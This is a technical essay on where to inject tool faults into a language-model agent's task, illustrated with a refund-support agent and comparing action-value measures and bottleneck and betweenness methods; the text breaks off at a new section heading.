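# Measuring which steps of an agent's task are decisive, in order to place faults there

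## Agents, faults and what makes a step decisive

Fault injection tests a system by deliberately causing errors and observing how it responds. Hardware engineers apply high voltages or extreme temperatures to chips. Software engineers make functions return errors to test recovery code that seldom runs otherwise. Developers now also use fault injection on language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. An agent might search a database, read the result, decide what to do next, and continue until it finishes or gives up. A developer might make the database time out during one call, or return a record that is a week out of date, and then check whether the agent still completes the task.

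Most steps in a long task are poor places for such an error. If the agent can get past the fault by repeating a search, the run ends much as it would have anyway, and the developer has paid for it without learning much. Researchers have proposed several measures for finding the steps where an error would change the outcome. Many come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, and they may not carry over to agents built on language models.

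### A refund, step by step

Suppose an agent handles support for an online shop, and a customer asks for a refund on a pair of headphones. The agent reads the refund policy. It searches for the order and finds two that match, because the customer bought the same headphones twice. It chooses one, issues the refund, and notifies the customer.

Test suites contain similar tasks. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes a retail shop with 15 tools. *CAST* (2026) counts 7 that write to the shop's records. The shop's instructions, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, require the agent to authenticate the customer first and to get an explicit "yes" before any action that updates the database. In one support task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), two customers have easily confused accounts, and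 the agent has to pick the correct one.

Each turn of the agent is a step, in which it reads what it has so far, takes one action (usually a tool call) and receives a result. The full sequence of steps in one attempt is a trajectory. An agent's policy (unrelated to the shop's refund rules) is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language-model agent, the rule is the model itself, and the situation is the whole history of messages, actions and results so far (Li, Jin and colleagues, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, 2026). Because the model samples its output, the same agent may pick the first order in one run and the second in the next.

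The return is the total reward from some point to the end of the attempt, often with later rewards counted a little less. In a video game, the reward is usually points. Agent tasks tend to have a single pass or fail at the end instead, and *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) makes this difference explicit. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the expected return is the probability of success.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines action value, written Q, as the expected value of doing a given action now and following the policy afterwards. In the refund task, the action value of "choose the first order" is the share of runs that would end well if the agent chose that order now and then carried on as usual. This value depends heavily on how the agent usually behaves. An agent that habitually rechecks the order number before paying will often catch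 a wrong choice, so the wrong choice has a fairly high action value. For an agent that never rechecks, the same choice may have an action value close to zero.

### Why developers break the tools

Benchmarks mostly run agents against tools that work, but deployed services often fail. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected failure reports from 1,774 public repositories of tool servers and injected faults in the same proportions as in the reports. The agents' average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The paper follows older engineering usage, in which a failure is the misbehaviour visible at the tool call and a fault is its underlying cause. From the agent's side, however, a failing server is itself a fault. Most work on agents uses "fault" in this looser sense, for any error deliberately introduced into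 what the tools do or return.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests whether a repair works. It records a normal run, replays it with one tool response changed, then adds a candidate fix and replays the same fault. On the weakest of the five agents tested, automatic retries raised success on timeouts from 3 cases in 10 to all 10. Success on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 with every fix tried.

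In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simulated retail support with injected tool failures. On tasks it had not seen, the model's success rate rose from 20.1 to 26.4 percent when tools failed and hardly changed when they worked.

The kind of fault makes a large difference. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared faults that produce an explicit error message with a fault that returns a plausible wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs with an error message and in 58.8 percent of runs with a wrong value. The second figure somewhat overstates how well they detected the fault, since they also reported problems in 26.8 percent of runs with no injected fault. In the refund task, a timeout on the order search will probably lead the agent to search again. If the search silently drops one of the two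 orders, the agent has no sign that there were two to choose between.

### The placement problem

If only 2 of a task's 20 steps matter to the outcome, a developer who places one fault at a random step in each run will need ten runs, on average, to hit one of those 2 steps.

The loss is worse when the developer wants to measure how much harm the fault does. Suppose the agent normally succeeds 80 percent of the time, a fault at either decisive step cuts this to 30 percent, and a fault anywhere else does nothing. A test that places the fault at a decisive step has to detect a drop of 50 points. By the usual statistical standards (5 percent significance, 80 percent power), that takes roughly a dozen runs with the fault and a dozen without. Random placement reduces the average drop to 5 points, which takes about 1,100 runs of each kind to detect.

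Random fault placement is common. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) borrows from chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a live service to see whether the rest keeps working. It gives every tool call a chance of failure, from about 5 to 30 percent depending on the setting. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) similarly varies the chance of a fault from 0 to 50 percent per eligible tool step. In a 20-step task with two decisive steps, a 10 percent chance of a fault at each step means that 88 percent of runs contain at least one fault, but only 19 percent contain one at a decisive step.

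Raising the fault rate is not much of a remedy. When a run has several faults, it is hard to tell which one caused the failure, and frequent faults can also make training less effective. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), occasional random tool errors during training left agents' performance about the same, but results clearly worsened when the error rate reached 10 percent. Kraishan injects only one fault per run, which avoids these problems. The fault goes into the first eligible call at or after a set step, whose number is half the number of user turns. In practice this came early, at a median of step 3. The placement is controlled, but it is not based on an estimate of which call matters.

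The figure of 2 steps in 20 is an illustration, and some tasks depend less on a few steps. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent from many points along 47 of its own failed runs to see where its chance of success disappeared. Some runs were what they call cliffs, where at least half of the loss came in one drop. Others were erosion, where no single drop accounted for half of the loss. These runs failed without injected faults, so injected faults may behave differently. But where the loss is gradual, choosing carefully where to place a fault helps less than the arithmetic above suggests.

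### The effect of a fault at one step

The quantity that a developer would like to know before placing a fault is its effect at that step:

$$\text{fault effect} = P(\text{success without the fault}) - P(\text{success with the fault})$$

Both probabilities are calculated from the same history, with the same agent acting afterwards. If the agent would complete the refund in 80 percent of runs without the fault, and in 50 percent when the search result is wrong, the fault effect is 0.3. The effect may be different for another agent, step or fault.

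Estimating directly how decisive a step is is simple but slow. The basic unit is AgentCheck's controlled comparison of two runs that initially differ in exactly one tool response. A single pair is weak evidence because agents vary so much between runs, even without a fault. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Against that baseline, only one of the four faults, a tool that disappears, clearly lowered the rate at which agents reached the expected end state (to 39.9 percent). The effects of the other three were within ordinary variation. Without the fault-free comparison, a developer would have blamed those three faults for many failures that had other causes.

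To estimate a fault's effect, the developer has to run the agent forward many times from each step. With 50 continuations with the fault and 50 without, the standard error of the effect is about 0.1 at worst, which is crude. A 20-step task then takes 2,000 continuations for one type of fault, and each further type adds 1,000. Shen and colleagues needed 331 continuations per trajectory on average, even though their adaptive schedule skipped most steps and they injected no faults.

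This is why every measure of a decisive step is an easier-to-compute stand-in for the fault effect. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) makes a closely related distinction for game-playing agents. It defines "true criticality" as the expected loss of reward when random actions replace the agent's own for a few steps, and "proxy criticality" as a quickly computed number that should rise and fall with true criticality. True criticality is not quite a fault effect, because measuring it forces the agent to act badly, while a corrupted tool result only makes a bad action more likely.

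A small formula shows what follows from that. Suppose the next action is either right or wrong, and the false result sways that one choice and nothing later. Let $p$ be the probability of the right action without the fault and $p'$ the probability with it. Then

$$\text{fault effect} = (p - p') \times (Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{wrong}})$$

The first factor is how much the fault changes what the agent is likely to do, and the second is how much that change harms the outcome. A step where the choice matters a great deal is still a poor target if the agent recognises the fault and $p'$ stays close to $p$. The formula is a simplification, because a false result often stays in the history and misleads the agent again later, but both factors still matter. The formula also shows where to put the error: to disturb the choice between the two orders, the developer corrupts the result of the search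 before it.

### What "critical" can mean

Writers on this subject call a step critical for at least three different reasons, and a measure that captures one may miss the others.

"Decisive" sometimes means that the choice of action matters at that step. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, describe criticality as how much the choice of action in a state influences the return. A state with only one available action therefore scores zero. In their shooting game, every state after the shot also scores zero, because the player can't redirect the bullet. Grushin and colleagues give the example of Pong, where the paddle can move up or down without harm while the ball is far away, but a wrong move loses the point when the ball is close.

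Other writers mean that the agent is likely to err at that step, which depends more on the agent than on the task. Research on using one program to teach another separates this meaning from the first. A teacher with a limited number of hints can give them where the choice matters most, a strategy that *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes as importance advising. Or the teacher can watch the student and step in when the student is about to do something the teacher would not, which *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as mistake correction. These strategies can select different steps, because a student may err constantly at steps that don't affect the outcome and almost never at the ones that decide the game.

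Faults have the most room to do harm at steps where the agent usually gets the right answer but a false result can lead it to a wrong one. A fault can't lower $p$ much where the agent already fails most of the time. If the agent picks the right order only one time in ten, for example, then $p$ is 0.1 and no fault can lower it by more than 0.1.

The remaining question is whether an error at this step can be undone. It partly overlaps with the first question, because an agent that can recover from a wrong action loses little by taking it, so $Q_{\text{wrong}}$ stays near $Q_{\text{right}}$. But some irreversible actions are harmless, such as deleting a scratch file that nobody needs. A coding agent's wrong diagnosis is reversible in principle, yet it may still make the run fail if the agent never revisits it. Researchers can usually observe only whether an agent recovered, not whether it could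 have. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls an error unrecoverable when no recovery was observed, and notes that recovery may have been possible.

Evidence of an error helps only if it arrives before the agent acts on the error. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted false facts in τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, such as the wrong option on an ordered item or a report of success for a change that never happened. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false fact and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence was visible before the agent first used the fact in 17 of these runs, and only afterwards in the other 27.

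In the refund task, the three meanings of "decisive" can point to different steps. Choosing between the two orders matters, and the agent may well get it wrong because the orders look alike, but it can still switch to the other order until the money moves. Once it has chosen an order, the agent will rarely make a mistake in issuing the refund itself, but this step is the commit point, where a wrong choice becomes a payment that the shop may never get back. A mistake in the customer's message can usually be fixed with one more message. A measure of the agent's uncertainty would probably single out the choice of order, while a list of irreversible actions would single out the payment. Which of these two steps should get the fault depends partly on what the developer wants from it. The fault with the largest effect is not always the best one for training, because common training methods learn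 from differences between attempts at the same task. As *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) explains, these methods get no signal when every attempt fails. A fault that the agent can't recover from is therefore of little use for training.

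## Measures computed from action values

The second factor in the formula for the fault effect, $Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{wrong}}$, is a difference between action values. Researchers in reinforcement learning have computed such differences since the 1990s, mostly to speed up training or to explain a program's behaviour. Four formulas from that work could help decide where to place faults. Each takes the Q values of the actions available to an agent at one step and returns a single number. The formulas often give conflicting results because they compare different actions.

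Three states from the refund task illustrate this. They are separate examples, and their values are illustrative. In state A, the agent has found two matching orders and must choose one. Choosing the right order has an action value of 0.90, and choosing the wrong one has a value of 0.10, which is above zero because the agent sometimes catches the mistake. In state B, the agent is wording its search. Three wordings work about equally well, with values of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, while a fourth returns another customer with a similar name and has a value of 0.10. In state C, the agent has already issued the wrong refund. Reporting the mistake has a value of 0.05, and carrying on has a value of 0.03.

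### The gap between the best two actions

The action gap dates from 2011, when Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain something practitioners kept noticing. Their programs often performed almost perfectly while the programs' estimates of Q were still far off. Such a program takes whichever action has the highest estimate, so an error does no harm until it puts a worse action on top. For two actions, the gap is

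$$g(s) = |Q^*(s,1) - Q^*(s,2)|$$

where $Q^*$ is the action value if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. As long as each estimate is off by less than half the gap, the program still picks the better action. In state A, where the gap is 0.80, the estimates can be off by almost 0.40 without consequence. A conference slide by Farahmand makes the point with photographs of cheesecake, fruit loaf and broccoli: the choice is easy when one option is far better, and when two are nearly equal it is "not a big deal" to pick the wrong one.

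The paper derives a bound from this, showing that if few states have small gaps, the loss in performance shrinks faster than the error in the estimates. In one simulated walk along a chain of 500 states, the loss was roughly proportional to the error raised to the power 1.85.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) defines the action gap for any number of actions as the value of the best action minus the value of the second best. By that definition, states B and C both have a gap of 0.02. Bellemare and colleagues changed the learning rule to widen action gaps, which makes a program less sensitive to errors in its estimates.

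*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) considers a program that picks actions by an approximate score. If no score is off by more than $\Lambda$, the program can choose wrongly only where the gap is at most $2\Lambda$, and it loses at most $2\Lambda$ by doing so. If the share of states with a gap below $u$ also shrinks at least as fast as $u^{\alpha}$, the average loss from such choices shrinks at least as fast as $\Lambda^{1+\alpha}$. Kolomeytsev constructs a case that attains this rate, so the exponent can't be improved.

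These results concern a program's own estimation errors. They apply to injected faults only if the fault, like an estimation error, makes some actions look better or worse to the agent than they are.

### The spread from best to worst

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, needed a measure for the hint-giving teachers mentioned earlier. They defined the importance of a state as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

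and credited the formula to a 1996 thesis by Clouse, who had used it to approximate how confident a learner was. Torrey and Taylor computed it from the teacher's fully learned values instead of the student's half-learned ones, which made it a better guide to what was at stake.

In the Pac-Man experiments, the teacher had 1,000 hints, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Saving the hints for states with a large spread was slightly better than giving them all at the start, though for some pairs of teacher and student the difference was within the noise. Hints helped more when the teacher knew the student's next action and gave a hint only if that action was a mistake. In the fault-effect formula, the spread partly reflects the second factor (the stakes) but doesn't measure the first (what the agent will do). The experiment suggests that the first factor matters at least as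 much.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used the same formula to choose clips of a program's play for people to watch:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The superscript $\pi$ means that the values assume the agent follows its own policy afterwards, including its mistakes. A developer placing faults needs this version because the same imperfect agent continues after the fault. The algorithm goes through 50 simulated games and keeps the five moments with the largest spread. It shows each as a clip of 40 consecutive states and leaves a gap between clips so that they don't overlap.

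Amir and Amir tested the clips on people. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty participants watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for choosing the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with high-spread clips as with clips from the start of the game. They were 2.4 times as high as with randomly chosen clips, a difference that was statistically significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. In a second study, with 48 participants, the odds were 3 times as high as with random clips, this time for every pair of agents. With a variant that avoids showing similar moments twice, they were 5 times as high.

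The comparison with random clips is the relevant one for placing faults, since random placement is the usual alternative. The studies show that moments with a large spread reveal more about an agent's ability than random moments do. None of the studies injected errors, so they don't show whether an error at those moments would do more damage.

Amir and Amir also note that the spread may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because an agent will never consider the worst one. They add that a poor agent may fail to recognise the states that people would call important, because the values come from the agent itself. They suggest the variance of the Q values, or measures of regret, as possible replacements.

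### Measures that use every action

The gap and the spread each use only two actions. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average of all of them:

$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)$$

where $\bar{Q}^{\pi}(s)$ is the plain average of the action values in that state. A state is critical by this definition if acting at random would turn out much worse than acting optimally. Their example is a self-driving car on a highway. With no other vehicles nearby, it can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but if the car in front brakes hard, only braking will do. The aim was to show people how a robot behaves in such states before they decide whether to trust it. Huang and colleagues also tried policy entropy, a measure of how undecided the agent is, and found the version based on Q values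 more reliable.

The fourth measure is the variance of Q across actions. In their first paper on criticality, Spielberg and Azaria suggested that criticality could be proportional to the variance of $Q^*$, but they mostly had a human set the criticality by judgement or a rule of thumb.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, derived the same quantity from a more basic idea. Before the agent acts, the final result is uncertain. Some of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which action the agent will take, and the rest from everything that happens later. Subtracting the second part from the total leaves

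$$\text{Var}_a\,[Q^{\pi}(s,a)]$$

with every action given equal weight. Pass-or-fail tasks make this easy to check. An agent choosing at random in state A would succeed half the time, so the outcome has a variance of 0.25. The variance of the Q values is 0.16, which means that the choice of order accounts for 64 percent of the uncertainty. In state C it accounts for less than 1 percent.

Karino and colleagues call the 10 percent of states with the highest variance critical. They first tested the measure in a maze divided by a column of cliffs with a single gap, and the variance was highest at the gap. They then had the program take the action with the highest estimated value 95 percent of the time at critical states and experiment freely elsewhere. The median number of steps needed to learn the shortest route fell from 22,815 to 6,450. The comparison program took its highest-valued action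 about as often overall, so the gain came from taking it at critical states in particular. This is some of the better evidence that a measure based on action values can pick out useful steps, although the experiment only tested whether they were useful for learning a maze.

Applied to the three refund states, the formulas give:

| State | Action values | Gap | Spread | Max minus mean | Variance |
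|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: choose between two orders | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| B: word the search | 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| C: wrong refund already sent | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The spread is the same for A and B, even though B has two good alternatives, because it depends only on the best and worst actions, which have the same values in both states. The gap is the same for B and C, although one careless search can ruin the task in B and the task is already almost certain to fail in C. The other two measures rank the states as most people would expect, with A first and C last, but partly because of how many actions each list contains.

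### From action values to the fault effect

Suppose a fault changes only the agent's next choice. The agent's chance of success at a step is the average of its action values, weighted by how likely it is to take each action. If $p(a)$ is the probability of an action without the fault and $p'(a)$ the probability with it, subtracting one average from the other gives

$$\text{fault effect} = \sum_a \big(p(a) - p'(a)\big)\,Q(a)$$

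With two actions this reduces to the earlier formula.

Suppose that in state A the agent normally picks the right order 95 percent of the time, and a misleading search result lowers this to 60 percent. The fault effect is $0.35 \times 0.90 - 0.35 \times 0.10 = 0.28$. In state B, the agent normally uses each of the three good wordings 33 percent of the time and the bad one 1 percent. A fault that makes the third wording look attractive changes these probabilities to 5, 5, 89 and 1 percent. The effect is $0.28 \times 0.90 + 0.28 \times 0.88 - 0.56 \times 0.86$, or about 0.017. This fault changes the agent's behaviour more than the one in state A, but causes about a seventeenth of the harm.

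A different fault in state B could be far worse. If a stale customer record raised the chance of the fourth search from 1 to 40 percent and lowered the other three to 20 percent each, the effect would be about 0.30, slightly more than in state A. Whether B is a good place for a fault therefore depends on which actions the fault makes more likely.

The formula also bounds the fault effect in terms of the gap and the spread. Let $m$ be the total probability that the fault moves from some actions to others. The effect is at most $m$ times the spread, and if all of that probability comes from the best action, it is at least $m$ times the gap. In state A the two bounds are equal, so any fault that moves 35 percent of the probability away from the right order has an effect of exactly 0.28. In state B, moving the same amount away from the best wording could have an effect anywhere from 0.007 to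 0.28. A large gap is thus a stronger reason to choose a step than a large spread, because the harm is then large whichever wrong action the agent takes.

Max minus mean is the exact effect of a fault that makes an agent choose at random when it would otherwise always choose the best action. An empty or garbled tool result might have nearly the same effect. The variance has no equally direct interpretation, but its square root is on the same scale as the other measures. The square root is 0.40 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.01 for C.

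Like the earlier formula, this one leaves out false results that go on misleading the agent. An example from Bellemare and colleagues shows how the damage can build up. An agent repeatedly decides whether to eat cake, which is pleasant but carries a 50 percent risk of trapping it in a bad state. Eating once and then abstaining reduces the agent's expected return by a small amount, $\epsilon$, so the action gap is $\epsilon$. But an agent whose estimates are slightly wrong will make the same mistake every time it faces the choice, for a total loss of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the loss is nearly double the gap. A wrong order number that stays in an agent's history can likewise affect the refund, the customer's message and the log entry, so the action values at the first of those steps would understate the harm.

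### Rare mistakes, long lists and sudden swerves

When the gap between action values is large, a mistake does more harm but is also less likely. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) describes both effects. Its method trains a program to imitate the best available action and weights each mistake in proportion to the gap, because counting all mistakes equally can produce surprisingly bad policies.

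Because of this trade-off, the best target for a fault depends on how strong the fault is. Suppose a fault can shift the agent's estimate of each action by at most 0.15, and the agent always takes the action that looks best. By Kolomeytsev's bound, the fault can overturn only choices with a gap of up to 0.30. It cannot change the choice at state A, and it does the most damage at a two-way choice with a gap just under 0.30. If the fault can shift the estimates by 0.50, state A becomes one of the best targets. Ranking steps by gap alone therefore suits strong faults, such as a false order record that the agent has no reason to doubt, but for weak faults it selects the steps that are hardest to disturb. Real agents sample their actions, so the threshold is less sharp in practice.

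A more awkward problem is that every measure depends on which actions are listed. A single terrible action makes the spread large, and a longer list is more likely to include one. Max minus mean depends on how many terrible actions there are. If the developer lists seven bad searches in state B instead of one, max minus mean rises from 0.215 to 0.566 and overtakes state A's, although the agent's situation hasn't changed. The variance rises to about 0.15 with three bad searches, then falls to 0.13 with seven.

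Adding bad actions to the list does not change the gap, but adding duplicates can change it greatly. If the list for state A contains two ways of choosing the right order, both worth 0.90, the best and second-best actions are equally good and the gap falls from 0.80 to zero.

Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a car on a straight, empty road. Nobody would call this situation critical, but every metre of the road is critical when measured by the spread, because the car might hit a wall if the driver suddenly turned the wheel. The variance could still be low, since most actions, such as a small change of speed, make no difference. Spielberg and Azaria propose weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it and then computing the variance, so that actions the agent would never take have no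 effect. Criticality then depends on the agent as well as the situation. They consider this natural because a three-point chance in basketball matters more for a professional, who may well score, than for a novice, who will almost certainly miss.

Weighting improves the comparison between states A and B. With the usual probabilities, the weighted variance is 0.030 in A and 0.006 in B, which makes A about five times as critical as B. The unweighted figures differed by less than half.

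However, the same weighting can hide good places for a fault. If the agent in state A were right 99 percent of the time instead of 95, the weighted variance would drop to 0.006, the same as in B, even though a fault would have more room to do harm in A. The relevant probabilities are those with the fault present, so a developer could count an action as plausible if the agent takes it reasonably often either with or without the fault. Checking this takes fairly little computation, because the developer only needs to sample the agent's next action a few dozen times from each version of the history, without running the task to the end.

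The action values may be wrong even when the list of actions is sensible. Amir and Amir found that participants clearly preferred the high-spread clips only for the best-trained agent. They suspected that the less trained agents had less accurate Q values, which were therefore less reliable for identifying important moments. Karino and colleagues left a 5 percent chance of experimenting at critical states for a similar reason.

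Random error also inflates the spread. Four actions that each succeed half the time have a true spread of zero, but if each estimate has a standard error of 0.07, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 0.15 on average. With 20 such actions, the average difference grows to about 0.26. Steps with many options would therefore look more critical than steps with few, even if the choice of action didn't affect success.

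### Agents that act by writing text

The agents in the experiments above had a few discrete actions (at most four moves in Pac-Man) or, for robots, a handful of continuous controls. But a language-model agent acts by writing text, and at every step it could write an almost unlimited number of different texts.

None of the four formulas identifies decisive steps when it is computed over everything an agent could write. The gap is zero in almost every state, because nearly any good tool call has an equivalent with an extra space or a reworded note. Some disastrous action is always possible, so the spread is roughly the value of the best action, which is 0.90 in states A and B and 0.05 in state C. The spread then measures how well the run is going, not whether the choice matters. Max minus mean has the same problem, because most possible strings are gibberish and pull the mean down to nearly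 zero. The variance is also nearly zero, since almost all the strings fail.

A version of this problem also arises with continuous actions. Huang and colleagues divide the range of actions into discrete pieces, and Karino and colleagues estimate the variance for a simulated walking robot from 1,000 randomly sampled actions. In *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026) point out that an action gap is almost always absent in such settings, because an action very close to the best one is almost as good. They instead measure how quickly the value falls as the action moves away from the best one. This works for prices and stock levels but is harder to apply to tool calls, where similar text is a poor guide to similar effects. Two order numbers that differ in one digit may belong to different customers, and two differently worded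 searches may return the same record.

Comparing only a limited set of candidates is more promising. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) does this for agents that build mathematical proofs step by step, and defines the gap at each step as the difference in value between the best and second-best candidates. Its theorem resembles Farahmand's. If few steps have small gaps, errors in the estimated values only slightly reduce the agent's chance of finding a proof. The theorem also requires a condition on which candidates the agent keeps.

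For the refund agent, a developer could sample the next action 20 times and merge actions that have the same effect, such as refunds of the same amount on the same order. Merging removes duplicates, and sampling removes the gibberish. But the spread still depends heavily on whether a rare action is sampled. In state B, each sample has a 1 percent chance of being the bad search, so about 82 percent of sets of 20 will miss it. The measured spread would be 0.04 in those sets and 0.80 in the others. Sampling again with the fault in the history helps here too, because if the fault makes the bad search likely, the search will show up in the samples.

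The developer still needs a value for each candidate, which a language model doesn't normally provide. It gives probabilities for the next piece of text, which indicate what the agent is likely to do, not how well that would turn out. Some training methods fit a separate function that estimates the chance of success from a given situation. Huang and colleagues note that such a function is enough to estimate Q, by trying each action for one step and scoring the situation it leads to. But developers who use a model through a commercial service rarely have access to such a function. They can estimate the values by running the agent forward repeatedly from each candidate, which is practical for detecting large differences but takes a very large number of runs for small ones. By the usual statistical standards, telling 0.90 from 0.10 takes a handful of runs per action, while telling 0.90 from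 0.88 takes about 3,800.

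## Bottlenecks, branching points and irreversible moves

Estimating action values at every step takes more runs than most developers can carry out. Mapping the task may take fewer. The map shows which situations lead to which others, which ones every successful run has to pass through, and which moves the agent can't take back. A developer can draw much of it from existing runs, without knowing the chance of success at each step.

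### How to find a bottleneck

The standard example of a bottleneck is a doorway between two rooms. A robot can move around the first room in many ways, but every route to the second goes through the door. Reinforcement learning researchers look for bottlenecks because they make good intermediate goals. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) lists three main ways to find them.

The oldest of the three methods, from McGovern and Barto's *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density* (2001), looks for states that are common on successful paths but not on unsuccessful ones. In the refund task, the list of matching orders appears in nearly every run, good or bad, so it doesn't qualify. "Right order selected" does, because failed runs seldom contain it. The method therefore tends to find the result of a good decision, and a developer who wants to disturb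 the decision itself has to intervene one step earlier. The method also needs at least one successful run, and usually many more.

*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) treats the task as a network of pipes. Each state is a junction, and each observed move between states is a pipe. The pipe's capacity is the share of visits to the first state that continue to the second. A standard algorithm then finds the cut, the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate the start from the goal. The method accepts the cut only if it crosses few pipes and leaves a sizeable region on each side. In a maze with two rooms, the program improved noticeably within 2 or 3 attempts, compared with about 25 for McGovern and Barto's method. If an agent picks the right order in 95 percent of refund runs and never goes back, the cut falls between the order list and the right order,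 because the capacity there is 0.95 and every other way of separating start from goal has a capacity of at least 1.

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, count how often a state lies on the shortest path between two others:

$$\text{betweenness}(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from state $s$ to state $t$, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$, and $w_{st}$ is a weight for the path's importance. States that score higher than their neighbours become intermediate goals. For tic-tac-toe, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win and 0 to the rest. The top-scoring position was one from which the player can set up a fork, which is two threats that the opponent can't both block.

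They also compared these goals with the same number of randomly chosen ones. In several small simulated worlds, programs learned much faster with the high-betweenness goals, while random goals helped only sometimes and a little. This is encouraging for beating random fault placement, but it shows only that bottlenecks are useful to reach, which doesn't mean that errors there are harmful.

### Betweenness in the refund task

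Suppose the refund task has ten states. From the customer's request, the agent searches by email or by name. Either search opens the customer's account, which leads to the order list. There the agent selects the right order or the wrong one, and can return to the list from either. The right order leads to the right refund and then to a message to the customer. The wrong order leads to a wrong refund, which ends the run. The graph leaves out pointless returns, such as searching again once the account is open.

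The account page lies between three earlier states and six later ones, so it scores 18. The order list scores 25. It lies between four earlier states and five later ones, which gives 20, and paths that go back from one selection to reach the other side add 5. Each path through a search counts only half because the other search is an equally short route.

| State | All paths | Only paths to a correctly notified customer |
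|---|---|---|
| Request received | 0 | 0 |
| Search by email | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Search by name | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Account open | 18 | 3 |
| Order list | 25 | 5 |
| Right order selected | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong order selected | 6 | 0 |
| Right refund issued | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong refund issued | 0 | 0 |
| Customer notified | 0 | 0 |

When all paths count equally, the order list correctly ranks first, but the account page ranks second, although the agent has nothing to decide there. Counting only paths that end well changes the ranking completely. The score then rises steadily towards the end of the task, because more states precede later ones.

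Much of the score therefore reflects position. In a chain of 20 steps with no choices, the two middle steps have a betweenness of 90 and the second step has 18, regardless of what happens at each step. Counting only paths from the request to the final message removes the position effect, but it also removes the ranking. The account page, order list, right order and right refund all score 1, because every successful run passes through them.

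### Decisions and blocked passages

A branching point is a state where the next action affects which endings the agent can still reach. One way to find such points is to count those endings. The refund task has two, a correctly notified customer and a wrong refund. Both remain possible until the agent issues a refund, so the strict count drops from two to one at the payment. If the agent never rechecks its selection, the ending is in practice settled earlier, when it leaves the order list. Counting endings also avoids treating duplicate actions as branches. For example, ten wordings of a search that all open the same account lead to the same endings.

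The account page is a bottleneck but not a branching point. The only sensible action there is to open the order list, so the agent's choice hardly matters. But if a fault takes the order service down permanently, an agent that normally succeeds 80 percent of the time will fail every run, however well it chooses.

The earlier formula for the fault effect misses this case because it assumes that the fault changes only the agent's next choice. If $Q'$ is the value of an action with the fault in place, the full effect is

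$$\text{fault effect} = \sum_a \big(p(a) - p'(a)\big)\,Q(a) + \sum_a p'(a)\,\big(Q(a) - Q'(a)\big)$$

The first sum is the harm from changing what the agent chooses, and the second is the harm from changing what its choices achieve. An outage adds mainly to the second sum. A false record adds to the first, and also to the second if it stays in the history and misleads the agent later. Bottlenecks are therefore good places to test outages, and branching points are good places to test false information. Either fault does little damage if the agent can easily get around it, as when a single retry fixes a timeout at a bottleneck.

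### Working backwards from a good outcome

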